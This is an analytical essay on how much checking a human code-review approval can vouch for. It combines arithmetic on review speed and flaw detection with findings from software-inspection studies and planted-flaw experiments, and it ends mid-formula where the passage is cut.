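# What a human approver could have checked, and what a sign-off can claim

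## What a sign-off records and how to estimate what was checked

A sign-off is a named person's recorded approval of a piece of work or a decision. Engineers sign off drawings, and programmers sign off changes to each other's code. Organisations use these records to support oversight claims, which are statements to others that a human reviewed, approved or supervised something. A sign-off normally applies to the whole piece of work, even if the approver had time to examine only a little of it. How much the approver could have examined depends on the size of the work, the time spent and the approver's expertise. If someone has measured how fast people can review such work and how many flaws they find, one line of arithmetic gives a rough estimate.

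### One approved change

Programmers on a shared project usually propose changes to the main code in a pull request rather than editing it directly. Before the changes join the main code, a colleague reads them, comments on particular lines and may ask for corrections, a process called code review. On GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code, the reviewer finishes by choosing "Comment", "Request changes" or "Approve". According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, "Approve" signals that the changes "are ready to merge", that is, to join the main code. A project's administrators can make this approval compulsory.

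Suppose a programmer submits 600 changed lines and a colleague approves them 15 minutes later. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, the technical description of what the site stores, the main fields of the resulting record are the approver's account, the state "APPROVED", the time of submission and an identifier for the exact version of the code. GitHub requires reviewers to write something when they comment or request changes, but not when they approve. An approval with no written comment is a silent approval. A substantive review includes at least one comment written by a human, even if it only points out a misspelt variable name.

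So the record shows exactly which text the colleague approved, but it has no field for which parts they read. GitHub's *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* recommends reviewing one file at a time and marking each as "Viewed", and a progress bar counts the marks. The marks are an aid for the reviewer and are not among the documented fields of an approval. The same guide tells reviewers to submit once they have finished "all the files you want".

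The record also doesn't include reading time. Its only time stamp is for when the colleague submitted the approval, not when they opened the change to read it. The only information about competence is the approver's standing in the project, such as "collaborator", which describes a relationship and doesn't measure skill.

A sign-off also doesn't record which question the approver tried to answer. "Ready to merge" could mean that the code works, that it is secure, or that the next programmer will be able to follow it. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a research survey, reports that most changes prompted by reviewers concern how easily the code can evolve, and that changes concerning function come second. An approver may therefore have checked readability closely and security hardly at all, without the record showing it.

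Other systems leave similar gaps. Gerrit, a review tool used by several large open-source projects, displays "Looks good to me, approved" when a reviewer agrees with a change and chooses the higher of two confidence levels. Outside software, *Signature manifestations*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a signed electronic record to include the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. The meaning partly indicates what question the signer was answering, but the section does not require the signer to state what they examined.

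A reader of the record may not be able to assume that a human was involved. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests within the same GitHub projects. Most of the AI-generated ones received no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews of the rest. Where humans took part, they were often steering an agent rather than giving a separate judgement of the code. The number of reviews in such a project therefore doesn't measure human oversight.

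There is also some evidence that a record of review, on its own, does little to distinguish good code from bad. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, linked review records to later defects in several open-source systems, including version 5.0.0 of Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Of the 254 Qt components in which developers fixed defects after release, 222 (87%) had a review on record for every change. The figure for all 1,339 components was 90%, so knowing that a Qt component had a complete set of reviews was almost no help in judging whether it was defective.

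### The estimate

Four quantities are enough for a first estimate of the checking behind an approval. The size of the work, S, is measured here in changed lines, and t is the time the approver spent on it. The inspection rate, r, is how much material a reviewer examines per hour, and it should be a rate at which someone has measured reviewers' performance. The detection rate, d, is the share of existing flaws that reviews at that rate were found to catch. Measuring d requires knowing how many flaws there are, so experimenters often add errors on purpose, called planted flaws.

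Coverage is the share of the work that the approver examined. Someone working at rate r for time t gets through r × t lines, which gives

coverage at rate r = min(1, r × t / S)

expected share of flaws found = d × min(1, r × t / S)

The minimum is needed because nobody can examine more than all of the work. An approver who takes longer than S / r may well find more, but including that in the estimate would require measuring d at the slower speed. Because d depends on speed, r and d should come from the same experiment. Pairing a speed from one study with a detection rate from another assumes that reviewers in both studies read at the same speed.

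In the example, S is 600 lines and t is 15 minutes. The implied rate, which is the size of the approved work divided by the recorded time, is 2,400 lines an hour. The colleague would have had to work at that rate to examine the whole change. If r is 200 lines an hour, a limit that researchers on software inspection commonly recommend, 15 minutes is enough for 50 lines, or 8% of the change. If d is 0.5, a round number chosen for the arithmetic, the expected share of flaws found is about 4%. If the change contained 24 flaws, we would expect the review to find one.

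| Time spent on 600 lines | Implied rate (lines per hour) | Coverage at 200 lines per hour | Expected share of flaws found, with d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2,400 | 8% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 600 | 33% | 17% |
| 3 hours | 200 | 100% | 50% |
| 6 hours | 100 | 100% | 50% |

The same two lines would apply to material other than code, such as contract pages or case files, given r and d measured for that material.

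Maritime rescue planners have long used a product of this kind. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* (1996) gives the probability that a search succeeds as the probability that the object is in the area searched, multiplied by the probability of detecting it if it is there. The manual warns planners against quoting the second number alone, because it describes only how well a crew searched a given area. Similarly, a reviewer's excellent detection rate doesn't help if they spend the quarter of an hour in the wrong file.

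### How far the figure can be off

The Coast Guard's first factor is the chance that the object lies in the area searched, which is different from the area's share of the map. The coverage formula uses the share of lines read where it should use the share of flaws in those lines. The two are equal only if flaws are evenly spread or the reviewer picks lines at random, and neither is likely. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* describes reviewers as opportunists who adjust what they look at as they come to understand the change. Suppose the colleague knows the project and goes straight to the 50 lines that handle passwords, which hold 40% of the flaws. The expected share found is then 0.5 × 40%, or 20%, nearly five times the first figure. If the colleague reads the first 50 lines on the screen and the flaws are all further down, the expected share is zero. With r and d fixed, the expected share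 found in 15 minutes can range from zero to 50%, depending on which lines the colleague reads.

Reviewers do not record how long they read, so when McIntosh and colleagues used an implied rate to flag "hastily reviewed" changes, they had to use the interval between upload and approval. They flagged any change approved faster than 200 lines an hour and regarded those reviews as certainly rushed. That seems right in most cases, though an approver who had watched the author write the code, or had read an earlier draft, would be an exception. The larger error is missing rushed reviews, because the interval includes time when the approver wasn't reading. If the colleague leaves the 600 lines until the next morning and then approves them after two minutes, the interval is about a day and the implied rate is 25 lines an hour. One partial remedy is to add up everything a person approved in a period,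 since someone who approved ten changes in one afternoon cannot have spent the whole afternoon on each.

The 4% is a benchmark, not a strict upper bound. The formula counts 50 lines as read carefully and the other 550 as unseen, but a colleague who skims all 600 will notice some errors, probably the glaring ones. Skimming the whole change finds more flaws than carefully reading a twelfth of it whenever the skim catches more than 1 flaw in 24, which is not hard for some kinds of flaw. The 4% is the share of flaws an approver could be expected to find, based on measured performance, if they read at the measured speed and had no special knowledge of where to look.

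A second approver adds more by reading different lines from the first than by rereading the same ones. For two independent searches of the same area, the Coast Guard multiplies the chances of missing. Searches with detection probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 both miss with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so together they detect with probability 0.88. Two approvers who each spend 15 minutes on different parts of the 600 lines would together find about 8% of the flaws. If both read the same 50 lines, they would find about 6%, or less if they tend to miss the same things.

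Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the standard result for a builder who makes a flaw and a checker who overlooks it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the two tend to fail on the same cases. It usually is positive, because some problems are hard for everybody. The same reasoning applies to two reviewers, so a second signature adds less protection than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

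A high implied rate has not reliably predicted defects after release. McIntosh and colleagues found that the proportion of hastily reviewed changes helped significantly to explain these defects in one of three models. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) reexamined the same Qt data, added data from Google's Chrome browser, and found that the influence of review measures, including rushed reviews, changed with the release and the choice of variables. Models without the review measures fitted as well or better. Earlier defects and the amount of changed code were the dependable predictors.

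This limits how the arithmetic can be used but does not make it wrong. A simple change by a careful author can pass review in one minute and do no harm. The implied rate helps show what the approver can vouch for, but it is weak evidence of whether the code is good.

### Where expertise comes in

Expertise raises both r and d. A reviewer who knows the project needs less time to work out what a function is for, so they can review faster at the same level of detection (a higher r). They also recognise more of the flaws on the lines they read (a higher d). *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) collects studies in which defects after release were more likely when reviewers had less reviewing experience or knew the project less well. The findings of Krutauz and colleagues are a reason to treat such correlations with caution, but the direction is what one would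 expect.

A single d for each person is still too coarse, because detection depends on the kind of flaw. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* reports that a reviewer's working memory affects how well they detect defects spread over several places in the code, where no single line looks wrong. A reviewer may have a d of 0.6 for ordinary logic errors and close to zero for cryptography errors. More time would not help this reviewer with the cryptography errors, because even at 100% coverage the expected share found stays close to zero.

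Proposals for checking human oversight use much the same quantities. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently. Its suggested indicators include the mean review time per case (t) and the detection rate for planted errors (d). Ghanem proposes to test reviewers' competence by measuring how many planted faults they catch without help, and would not count approval by someone who lacks the competence, information or time as oversight.

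When the work comes from a machine, d needs another correction for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments in which users often accepted incorrect AI recommendations, and explanations attached to the output did not reliably prevent this. Ghanem cites older research in which experts monitoring automated systems lost their vigilance when the automation was reliably right and recovered it when its reliability varied. So a detection rate measured on code written by human colleagues may be too high when the same reviewer checks code from an AI agent that is usually correct.

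A person who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it, and Ghanem recommends that reviewers record their own judgement first. GitHub's guide for reviewers, by contrast, suggests asking Copilot Chat, the site's AI assistant, what a pull request is for and why the changes were needed before reading the changed lines. The reviewer then begins with the machine's account of what the change is supposed to do, though not with its verdict on the code.

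### Capacity

The same arithmetic scales up to an organisation. Let V be the number of outputs that need review in a given period, L the reviewer time that one output takes at the required depth, and C the reviewer time available. Full review of everything is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

Naito (2026) states the condition in this form in *Flow-by-Flow*. When it fails, the ratio C / (V × L) is below one, and reviewers must either skip some outputs or check each less thoroughly. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, which is fair. The multiplication is hard to dispute, but L depends on how thorough a review the institution requires, so the institution can always restore the inequality on paper by requiring a less thorough one.

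Eight reviewers with five hours a week each have 40 hours in total. A 600-line change takes three hours at 200 lines an hour, so they can fully review 13 such changes a week. If programmers submit 40, full review would take 120 hours, so average coverage is one third. If every change contains one flaw and d stays at 0.5, the reviewers find between six and seven flaws in a week with 13 changes and miss about as many. In a week with 40 changes, they still find between six and seven because their hours have not grown, but they miss about 33. A manager who tracks only the flaws found would notice no difference. Naito makes the general point that institutions respond to the errors they detect, while undetected errors accumulate as volume grows.

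The hours also have to come from people qualified to do the review. Forty hours from reviewers who cannot judge cryptographic code add nothing to the capacity for reviewing it. Meeting the condition does not show that anybody spent the scheduled hours on review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) separates oversight capacity, the expertise and resources for understanding and controlling a process, from the oversight that an organisation achieves, and notes that cost or negligence can keep achieved oversight well below capacity.

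*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who work with AI coding agents. Of 202 respondents, 140 (69%) agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents generate. More than half found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and about as many had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible.

Naito calculates that if the load V × L grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers means it takes 2.6 years longer for the load to exceed capacity.

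## How fast software can be inspected

The estimate's rate of 200 lines an hour comes from research on software inspection, which began at IBM in the 1970s. Researchers have since proposed limits from about 100 to 500 lines an hour, but have rarely measured speed and defect detection in a way that shows whether one affects the other.

### Inspection at IBM

Michael Fagan introduced formal inspection at IBM and published the method in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. A team of about four does the work: a moderator, the designer, the programmer who wrote the code and a tester. Each member first studies the material alone, which Fagan calls preparation. The team then meets, and a reader paraphrases the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. When someone spots an error, the moderator notes it and the reader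 goes on, because the meeting is only for finding errors. The programmer repairs them afterwards and the moderator checks the repairs. If the repairs touched more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again. Fagan limited each meeting to two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that.

In a Fagan inspection, the reader goes through everything, so the team cannot skip a file as an approver on GitHub can. Coverage in the estimate is therefore 100% by design, and any errors the team misses are failures of detection.

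For systems programming, such as parts of an operating system, Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. The meeting rate alone leaves out the time spent reading in preparation. A participant who does both gets through about 68 lines per hour of their own time. The 600-line change from the previous section would take each person 8.8 hours, and a team of four about 35 hours, before any repairs. Fagan called the rates conservative and offered them as a starting point for schedules. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development* (1977), a manual for customers, likewise told each site to adapt the time estimates to its own conditions.

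Fagan's best-known detection figure, 82%, comes from a business application of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at the insurer Aetna. Teams of three to five people inspected its design and then its code, and found 38 errors per thousand statements. Unit testing, in which programmers run each part separately, found another 8 per thousand. Acceptance testing and the first six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82% of all known errors. Team members prepared for the code meetings at 709 statements an hour, and the meetings covered 539 an hour, more than three times the rate for systems programming. Pairing the 82% with 150 lines an hour therefore combines two different kinds of work. The 82% is also the combined result of teams inspecting both the design and the code, so it is not a detection rate for one approver reading once.

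The percentage of defects that inspectors are reported to catch is a share of those found so far, not of all that exist. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) explain in *A Review of Software Inspections* that researchers use this total because nobody knows how many defects a program contains. The total can only grow. The review lists results of 93% for a 6,000-line IBM program and 70% for a project at the computer maker Bull HN, where the count stopped at the end of system testing. Suppose inspectors find 70 defects and testers find 30. The inspectors' share is 70%, but it drops to 58% if customers later report 20 more. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting flaws, because they then know how many there are to find.

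### Programmers who review their own code

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) gives the most useful evidence on review speed, because it relates speed to the share of defects removed and allows for differences in skill. The data came from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers write a series of programs and log their time and defects at each step. Programmers review their own designs and code before testing them. The log continues through testing, so it also includes defects that the reviews missed but the programmers found by the end.

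One data set had 371 programs and the other 246. A simple correlation between speed and detection could mislead if the better programmers also read more slowly, so Kemerer and Paulk included developer ability and other features of the work in their regressions. They also fitted mixed models, which can give each programmer a separate baseline. Review rate still had a significant effect. At the recommended 200 lines an hour or less, programmers found more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two thirds in design reviews.

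These averages cover everyone who read at 200 lines an hour or less, including people who read at 100 or slower. If people find more when they read more slowly, a programmer going at exactly 200 would probably find a little less than the group average.

*Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), a later analysis of data from the same courses, reports that design reviews caught 53% of the defects that programmers introduced during design. This may be lower than the figure of nearly two thirds because the later data included people who read faster than the limit, or because the programmers and assignments differed.

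Programmers who review their own code already know what every function is for, so 200 lines an hour is probably too fast for an independent approver to find defects as well as they do.

Authors are at a disadvantage when reviewing their own work because they still have the misunderstandings that caused their errors. Under NASA's standard for formal inspections (2013), authors may not read their own work out to the team, because they tend to read what they meant rather than what they wrote. An independent approver should be better at catching such errors, for example a misread requirement. Whether this disadvantage outweighs the author's advantage probably depends on the flaw, and data from authors alone cannot show which is larger.

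An approver also sees a different mix of defects. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005), a related doctoral thesis on the same kind of data, places code review before compiling, when a program translates the code into a form the computer can run and rejects anything that breaks the language's rules. Some defects in such a review are therefore slips that a compiler would catch in seconds. An approver usually receives code after the author has compiled and perhaps tested it, which removes the easier defects, so a detection rate of one half may be too high for those that remain.

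Data from self-review also cannot show how much reviewers defer to an author, because the reviewer is the author. So the result that carries over best to reviewing someone else's work is that a programmer of given ability finds a smaller share of the defects when reading faster. The actual share found carries over less well.

Paulk found that programmer ability significantly affected software quality, but years of experience, which people often use as a stand-in for ability, did not. An organisation that knows only an approver's seniority therefore knows little about their detection rate. Paulk also found that people may perform reviews consistently and still read faster than the recommended rate.

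### The Cisco limits

The speed limits that programmers now quote most often come from a study at Cisco Systems, where 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, a conferencing product, for ten months ending in 2006. Smart Bear Software, which sold the review tool they used, analysed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports Smart Bear's conclusions that reviewers should look at no more than 200 to 400 lines at once, go no faster than about 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. Above 1,000 lines an hour, one can probably conclude that "the reviewer isn't actually looking at the code at all".

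Cisco's developers seem to have worked well outside these limits. Their 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review, which is more than three times the stated maximum. A few very large changes may have raised the average.

Smart Bear was selling the review tool used in the study, and the study had no control group. In *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a commentary on the full study, Conley is wary of the sales pitch, especially the claim that reviews with the tool were as effective as formal inspection and much faster. Smart Bear's commercial interest gives more reason to doubt that comparison than to doubt the speed limits, which would apply equally to a competitor's tool.

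A bigger problem is that nobody knew how many defects the Cisco code contained, so Smart Bear measured "review effectiveness" by the number found per thousand lines. In a random sample of 300 reviews, it counted as a defect any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. According to Conley, 61% of these reviews found no defects, and the average was 32 per thousand lines. The number found per thousand lines fell as reading speed rose, and Smart Bear took its limit from that curve.

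Smart Bear also reported that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour, and that this yield was constant across reviews. If so, the curve has to fall. A reviewer who finds k defects an hour and reads r lines an hour finds 1,000 × k / r defects per thousand lines. With k fixed at 15, the results for the 600-line change would be:

| Speed (lines per hour) | Time on 600 lines | Defects found at 15 an hour | Defects found per 1,000 lines |
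|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 hours | 45 | 75 |
| 400 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 22.5 | 37.5 |
| 500 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 18 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 36 minutes | 9 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 18 minutes | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Each doubling of speed halves the figure in the last column, with no threshold at 500 or 1,000. On a graph, the curve drops steeply and then flattens, so readers can easily mistake the apparent bend for a limit.

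The same arithmetic gives roughly the limit that Smart Bear reported. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour matches the average of 32 per thousand lines when reading 469 lines an hour. If the hourly count stays at 15, the number found per thousand lines falls as reading speed rises, however attentive the reviewer is. Conley quotes the study as saying that reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour were above average, and that reviews faster than 450 were below average in 87% of cases.

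The recommendation on size has the same weakness. If people spend about an hour on a review whatever its length, they find about 15 defects in either 200 lines or 1,000, so the number of defects per thousand lines falls from 75 to 15. Smart Bear explains that the one-hour limit follows partly from the other two limits, since 400 lines at 400 lines an hour takes one hour. It adds that many other studies find that concentration fails after 60 to 90 minutes, which agrees reasonably well with Fagan's two hours.

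Slow reading is still useful, because with a constant yield per hour, a reviewer who spends twice as long on the same code finds twice as many defects. The yield must drop eventually, since the code has a limited number of defects. The Cisco figures support spending more time but do not show a speed at which review stops working. The remark about 1,000 lines an hour may well be true of many reviewers, since that speed leaves 3.6 seconds for each line, but the curve is not evidence for it.

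Finding few defects per thousand lines can also mean that the code was good, and reviewers may hurry through a change because it is simple. Smart Bear gave a similar explanation for another result in the study. In about 15% of reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviews found hardly any defects. Smart Bear sampled 300 of them, saw that reviewers still argued and asked questions, and concluded that writing the notes had led authors to fix their own mistakes first. Conley suspected instead that the notes had put reviewers "in the passenger seat". The number of defects found isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, or whether a fast review found little because the code was good or because the reviewer read it poorly.

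### The Lucent experiment

Random assignment removes much of this ambiguity. If chance decides which code gets which kind of inspection, good and bad code should be spread evenly, and a difference in defects found per line is more likely to reflect the inspection. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, did this at Lucent Technologies with professional developers writing a compiler for a telephone switching system. They ran 88 inspections over 18 months. For each one, they randomly chose the number of reviewers (one, two or four), the number of sessions (one or two) and whether the author had to repair the defects from the first session before the second. They also picked the reviewers at random from a pool of 11.

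Porter and colleagues concluded that team size and number of sessions had no significant effect on defect detection. Four reviewers found no more defects than two, and two separate teams found no more than one team with the same total number of people. Single reviewers did worse than pairs, however, and the researchers dropped one-person, single-session inspections after seven of them because they found so little.

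The result for single reviewers matters here because projects often require only one person's approval, but it is also the least certain part of the experiment. In *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) reanalysed the same 88 inspections to see what else explained the number of defects found. Two reviewers, labelled B and F, made a large difference whenever they took part, and F never happened to do a one-person, single-session inspection. Once the model accounted for the code and these two reviewers, team size had no significant effect.

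The reanalysis also compared how much of the variation in defects each factor accounted for, measured by the sum of squares. Team size, sessions and repair together accounted for about 8 units. The size of the code accounted for 60, the part of the compiler it belonged to for 44, and the presence of reviewers B and F for 67. Authors mostly worked on their own parts of the compiler, so the 44 may partly reflect who wrote the code. About half of the variation remained unexplained. For someone reading an approval record, who reviewed which code seems to matter more than how many people signed.

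Neither analysis tested speed. Lucent set a limit of 300 lines in at most two hours, or 150 lines an hour, and reviewers generally kept to it. Reviewers who spent longer on preparation tended to find more defects, but the correlation was only 0.26. Porter and colleagues also warn that the effect may run both ways, because a reviewer who keeps finding defects takes longer. The same warning applies to any study that measures reviewers' speed without assigning it, including those by Smart Bear and by Kemerer and Paulk.

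The Lucent data give a reason to doubt that an independent reviewer finds half of the defects. If four reviewers each found half independently, 11 of every 15 defects the group found would be on more than one reviewer's list. In Lucent's four-person inspections, the median overlap after preparation was zero. It was also zero for pairs, where the expected overlap would be a third. Some of this is chance, because each piece of code had few defects, and reviewers who look for different things will overlap less. Few of the Lucent developers had much experience with C++, the language they were using. Even so, four people are unlikely to overlap so little unless most of them find well under half of the defects.

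Only 18% of the issues recorded at the Lucent meetings were true defects, meaning the author had to change how the program ran. Another 60% concerned readability or coding standards, and 22% led to no change. Smart Bear's definition at Cisco would have counted the 60% as defects too. A reviewer who makes many comments may therefore have found few functional errors, and detection rates from studies that define defects differently are not comparable.

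### Pages per hour at NASA

NASA adopted Fagan's method in the 1980s and has since recorded its inspections mostly in pages, because its teams inspect many documents besides code. *An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, covers 203 inspections from 1987 to 1990 at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds NASA's uncrewed spacecraft. Only 34 of them were inspections of code. Teams that covered more pages in a meeting found fewer defects per page, and the laboratory recommended at most 40 pages in a two-hour meeting. The Cisco curve shows the same relationship in different units, and both results have the same weakness.

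Finding one defect at the laboratory took 1.1 hours of staff time, including planning and preparation. That is about 0.9 defects an hour, against 15 at Cisco. The sixteenfold gap probably comes from what each organisation counted rather than from skill. The laboratory counted the whole team's hours and left out spelling and grammar errors, while Cisco's count covered one short online review and any resulting change. A manager who took either figure as the normal hourly rate would badly misjudge the other organisation.

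In the early 1990s NASA turned such data into rules for team size, meeting length and pages per hour. In *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, Shull and Seaman (2008) tested the rules on data from 2,529 inspections across 81 projects. Before 1995, inspections that kept to the recommended page rate found an average of 15.6 defects, compared with 7.4 for the others. From 1995 on, the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, which was not a significant difference. Only 23 of the later inspections had kept to the rule, so a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Shull and Seaman also plotted the results and found no obvious natural thresholds.

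Their combined data show, as the Cisco data do not, that inspections that kept to the page rate found more defects per page but fewer per hour of effort. This is what one would expect if inspectors find the obvious errors first and take longer to find the rest. Choosing a recommended speed is therefore partly a decision about money. *Evaluating Heuristics for Planning Effective and Efficient Inspections*, a later analysis of NASA's records, supports raising the recommended page rate and concludes that planners must choose between efficiency and effectiveness, since a good compromise may not exist.

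A reviewer's technique may matter as much as their reading speed. NASA's standard cites studies in which inspection teams were up to a third less effective when reviewers had no checklist or clear focus. Porter and colleagues argued from the Lucent data that better techniques for finding defects would help more than further changes to the size or number of teams. An approval record rarely shows which technique the approver used.

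### A benchmark and its spread

The best available benchmark for one person reviewing code is 200 lines an hour, because it is the only rate here that comes with a detection rate from the same data and with controls for ability. The detection rate at that speed is about half, which is probably too high for an independent approver, given the overlap at Lucent and the slips that compilers now remove. A reasonable range for review speed is 150 to 500 lines an hour.

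| Rate (lines per hour) | Basis | Time for 600 lines | Coverage in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Meeting rate for systems code (Fagan); house limit at Lucent (Porter and colleagues) | 4 hours | 6% |
| 200 | Limit tested on self-reviews (Kemerer and Paulk) | 3 hours | 8% |
| 500 | Upper limit from Cisco (AgileConnection) | 1 hour 12 minutes | 21% |

The detection rate of one half applies only to the middle row. No study here measured what share of defects a single reviewer finds at 500 lines an hour, so the row for that speed can support a claim about how much code the reviewer covered, but not about how many flaws they found.

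The right rate within the range depends on the kind of code. Fagan's figures suggest that a team can go several times faster through a business application than through part of an operating system. *Analyzing inspection data for heuristic effectiveness* (Shull, Seaman and Diep, 2012) reports that the value of inspections varies widely even within one organisation, so an organisation with its own measurements should prefer them. Fagan's teams and the programmers in the training courses read whole programs, whereas an approver on GitHub reads changed lines and may also need to read a good deal of the unchanged code around them. The sensible rate for changed lines is therefore towards the lower end of the range.

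Approving the 600 lines after 15 minutes implies a rate of 2,400 lines an hour, nearly five times the fastest limit in the table, so the choice of benchmark hardly matters. It matters much more for a colleague who spends 90 minutes on the same lines, at 400 lines an hour. That colleague had time to examine all 600 lines by the Cisco limit, but only half of them by the rate that Kemerer and Paulk tested.

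## Experiments that plant flaws in code under review

The inspection records from Cisco and NASA show which defects reviewers found, but not which ones they missed, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. Collecting more reviews does not help. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), a large study of AI-written reviews of AI-generated changes, describes how the reviewers behaved but not whether they were right. It suggests, as a next step, putting known defects into realistic pull requests and seeing which ones reviewers catch.

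A detection rate measured with planted flaws applies only to flaws like those, and the experimenter decides how hard they are to spot. Volunteers also know they are in a study, and every change they review contains a flaw. A working reviewer may see twenty harmless changes in a row and become less alert, so the rates below are probably higher than in daily work.

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, and none of the developers found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so finding many may partly reflect a readiness to flag code and does not by itself show that a reviewer is accurate.

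### When nobody mentions security

The developers in that experiment knew they were looking for security problems, but an approver on GitHub usually is not told to look for them. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, tested this situation online with 146 participants, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. They asked each participant to review about 140 lines of Java from a program for managing employees' holidays, without telling them that the study was about security.

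The researchers had written the code and planted one of two vulnerabilities in it, chosen at random for each participant. In one version, the program pasted an employee's ID straight into a database query, so an attacker could enter part of a command instead of an ID, a well-known attack called SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted a number without checking its range, and users could gain by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from failing to check input, and participants could spot either from the changed lines alone.

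In the first review, 52 of 80 participants (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number, although the two flaws had the same cause and the code was nearly identical. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 of the 146 participants (52%) found.

The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let them look again. Of the 80 people who had missed it the first time, 20 found it. Most of the 20 seem to have already had the knowledge but had been looking for other things, as several of them explained. Some of the other 60 lacked the knowledge, and eight of those whose code had the unchecked number mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Nobody who had missed the ordinary bug reported it in the second review.

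Participants who reviewed code often, or who thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own, were more likely to find the flaw the first time. Years of professional experience made no significant difference, which agrees with Paulk's finding that years of experience are a poor measure of ability.

Braz and colleagues excluded anyone who left no remarks in the first review. Their rates therefore apply only to reviewers who commented, and someone who approves without comment may well do worse.

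### Asking for security

A second experiment tested the instruction itself. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 participants 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. The code contained two planted vulnerabilities. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and readable password to a log file. It also scrambled passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

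The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first received no instruction about security, and the second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues. The other two were told the same and also received a checklist. One got a general list of 22 items, and the other got a list of seven tailored to this change.

| Instruction | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the use of MD5 |
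|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with 7-item tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made detection eight times as likely, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares detections per miss. Without the instruction, reviewers found the two flaws 8 times and missed them 58 times. With the instruction alone, they found them 44 times and missed them 38 times, so the odds rose about eightfold. The share of flaws found rose from 12% to 54%, a little over fourfold, which is still a very large effect for one added request.

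Neither checklist produced a significant further improvement, even though the tailored one contained only items relevant to the code. Some participants ignored the list or read it after finishing, and the groups may have been too small to detect a small benefit. NASA's standard cites studies in favour of giving reviewers a checklist or a clear focus, and in this experiment a clear focus was enough without a checklist.

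Participants who spent longer on the review were more likely to notice the logged password, but time spent was not significantly related to finding MD5. People who missed MD5 often said they had not known it was unsafe. They would not have learned this by reading the code for longer, but they might have by searching the web.

The review page displayed the whole change and participants had to scroll through it to finish, so coverage was complete in the sense that all the code appeared on their screens. Yet only one of the 33 uninstructed reviewers noticed the logged password. One of the others explained having looked at structure and readability instead of security. An honest approval from that reviewer would have been evidence only about structure and readability. Because an approval is evidence only about what the reviewer was checking for, the detection rate in the estimate has to be measured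 on reviewers who were checking for the same thing.

Code reviewers do not usually seem to focus on security. In *A security perspective on code review*, di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) found that only about 1% of reviewers' comments on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned security. This figure somewhat understates how often reviewers consider security, because a reviewer who checks for vulnerabilities and finds none may write nothing.

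At 200 lines an hour, the colleague from the earlier example could cover all 600 lines in three hours. Even then, if this colleague resembles the uninstructed participants, the chance of noticing a flaw like the logged password is about 3%.

### Adding reviewers

A project could instead ask more people to review. The Coast Guard's rule for two independent searches extends to n independent reviewers who each have a probability d of finding a particular flaw. The probability that at least one of them finds it is

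1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

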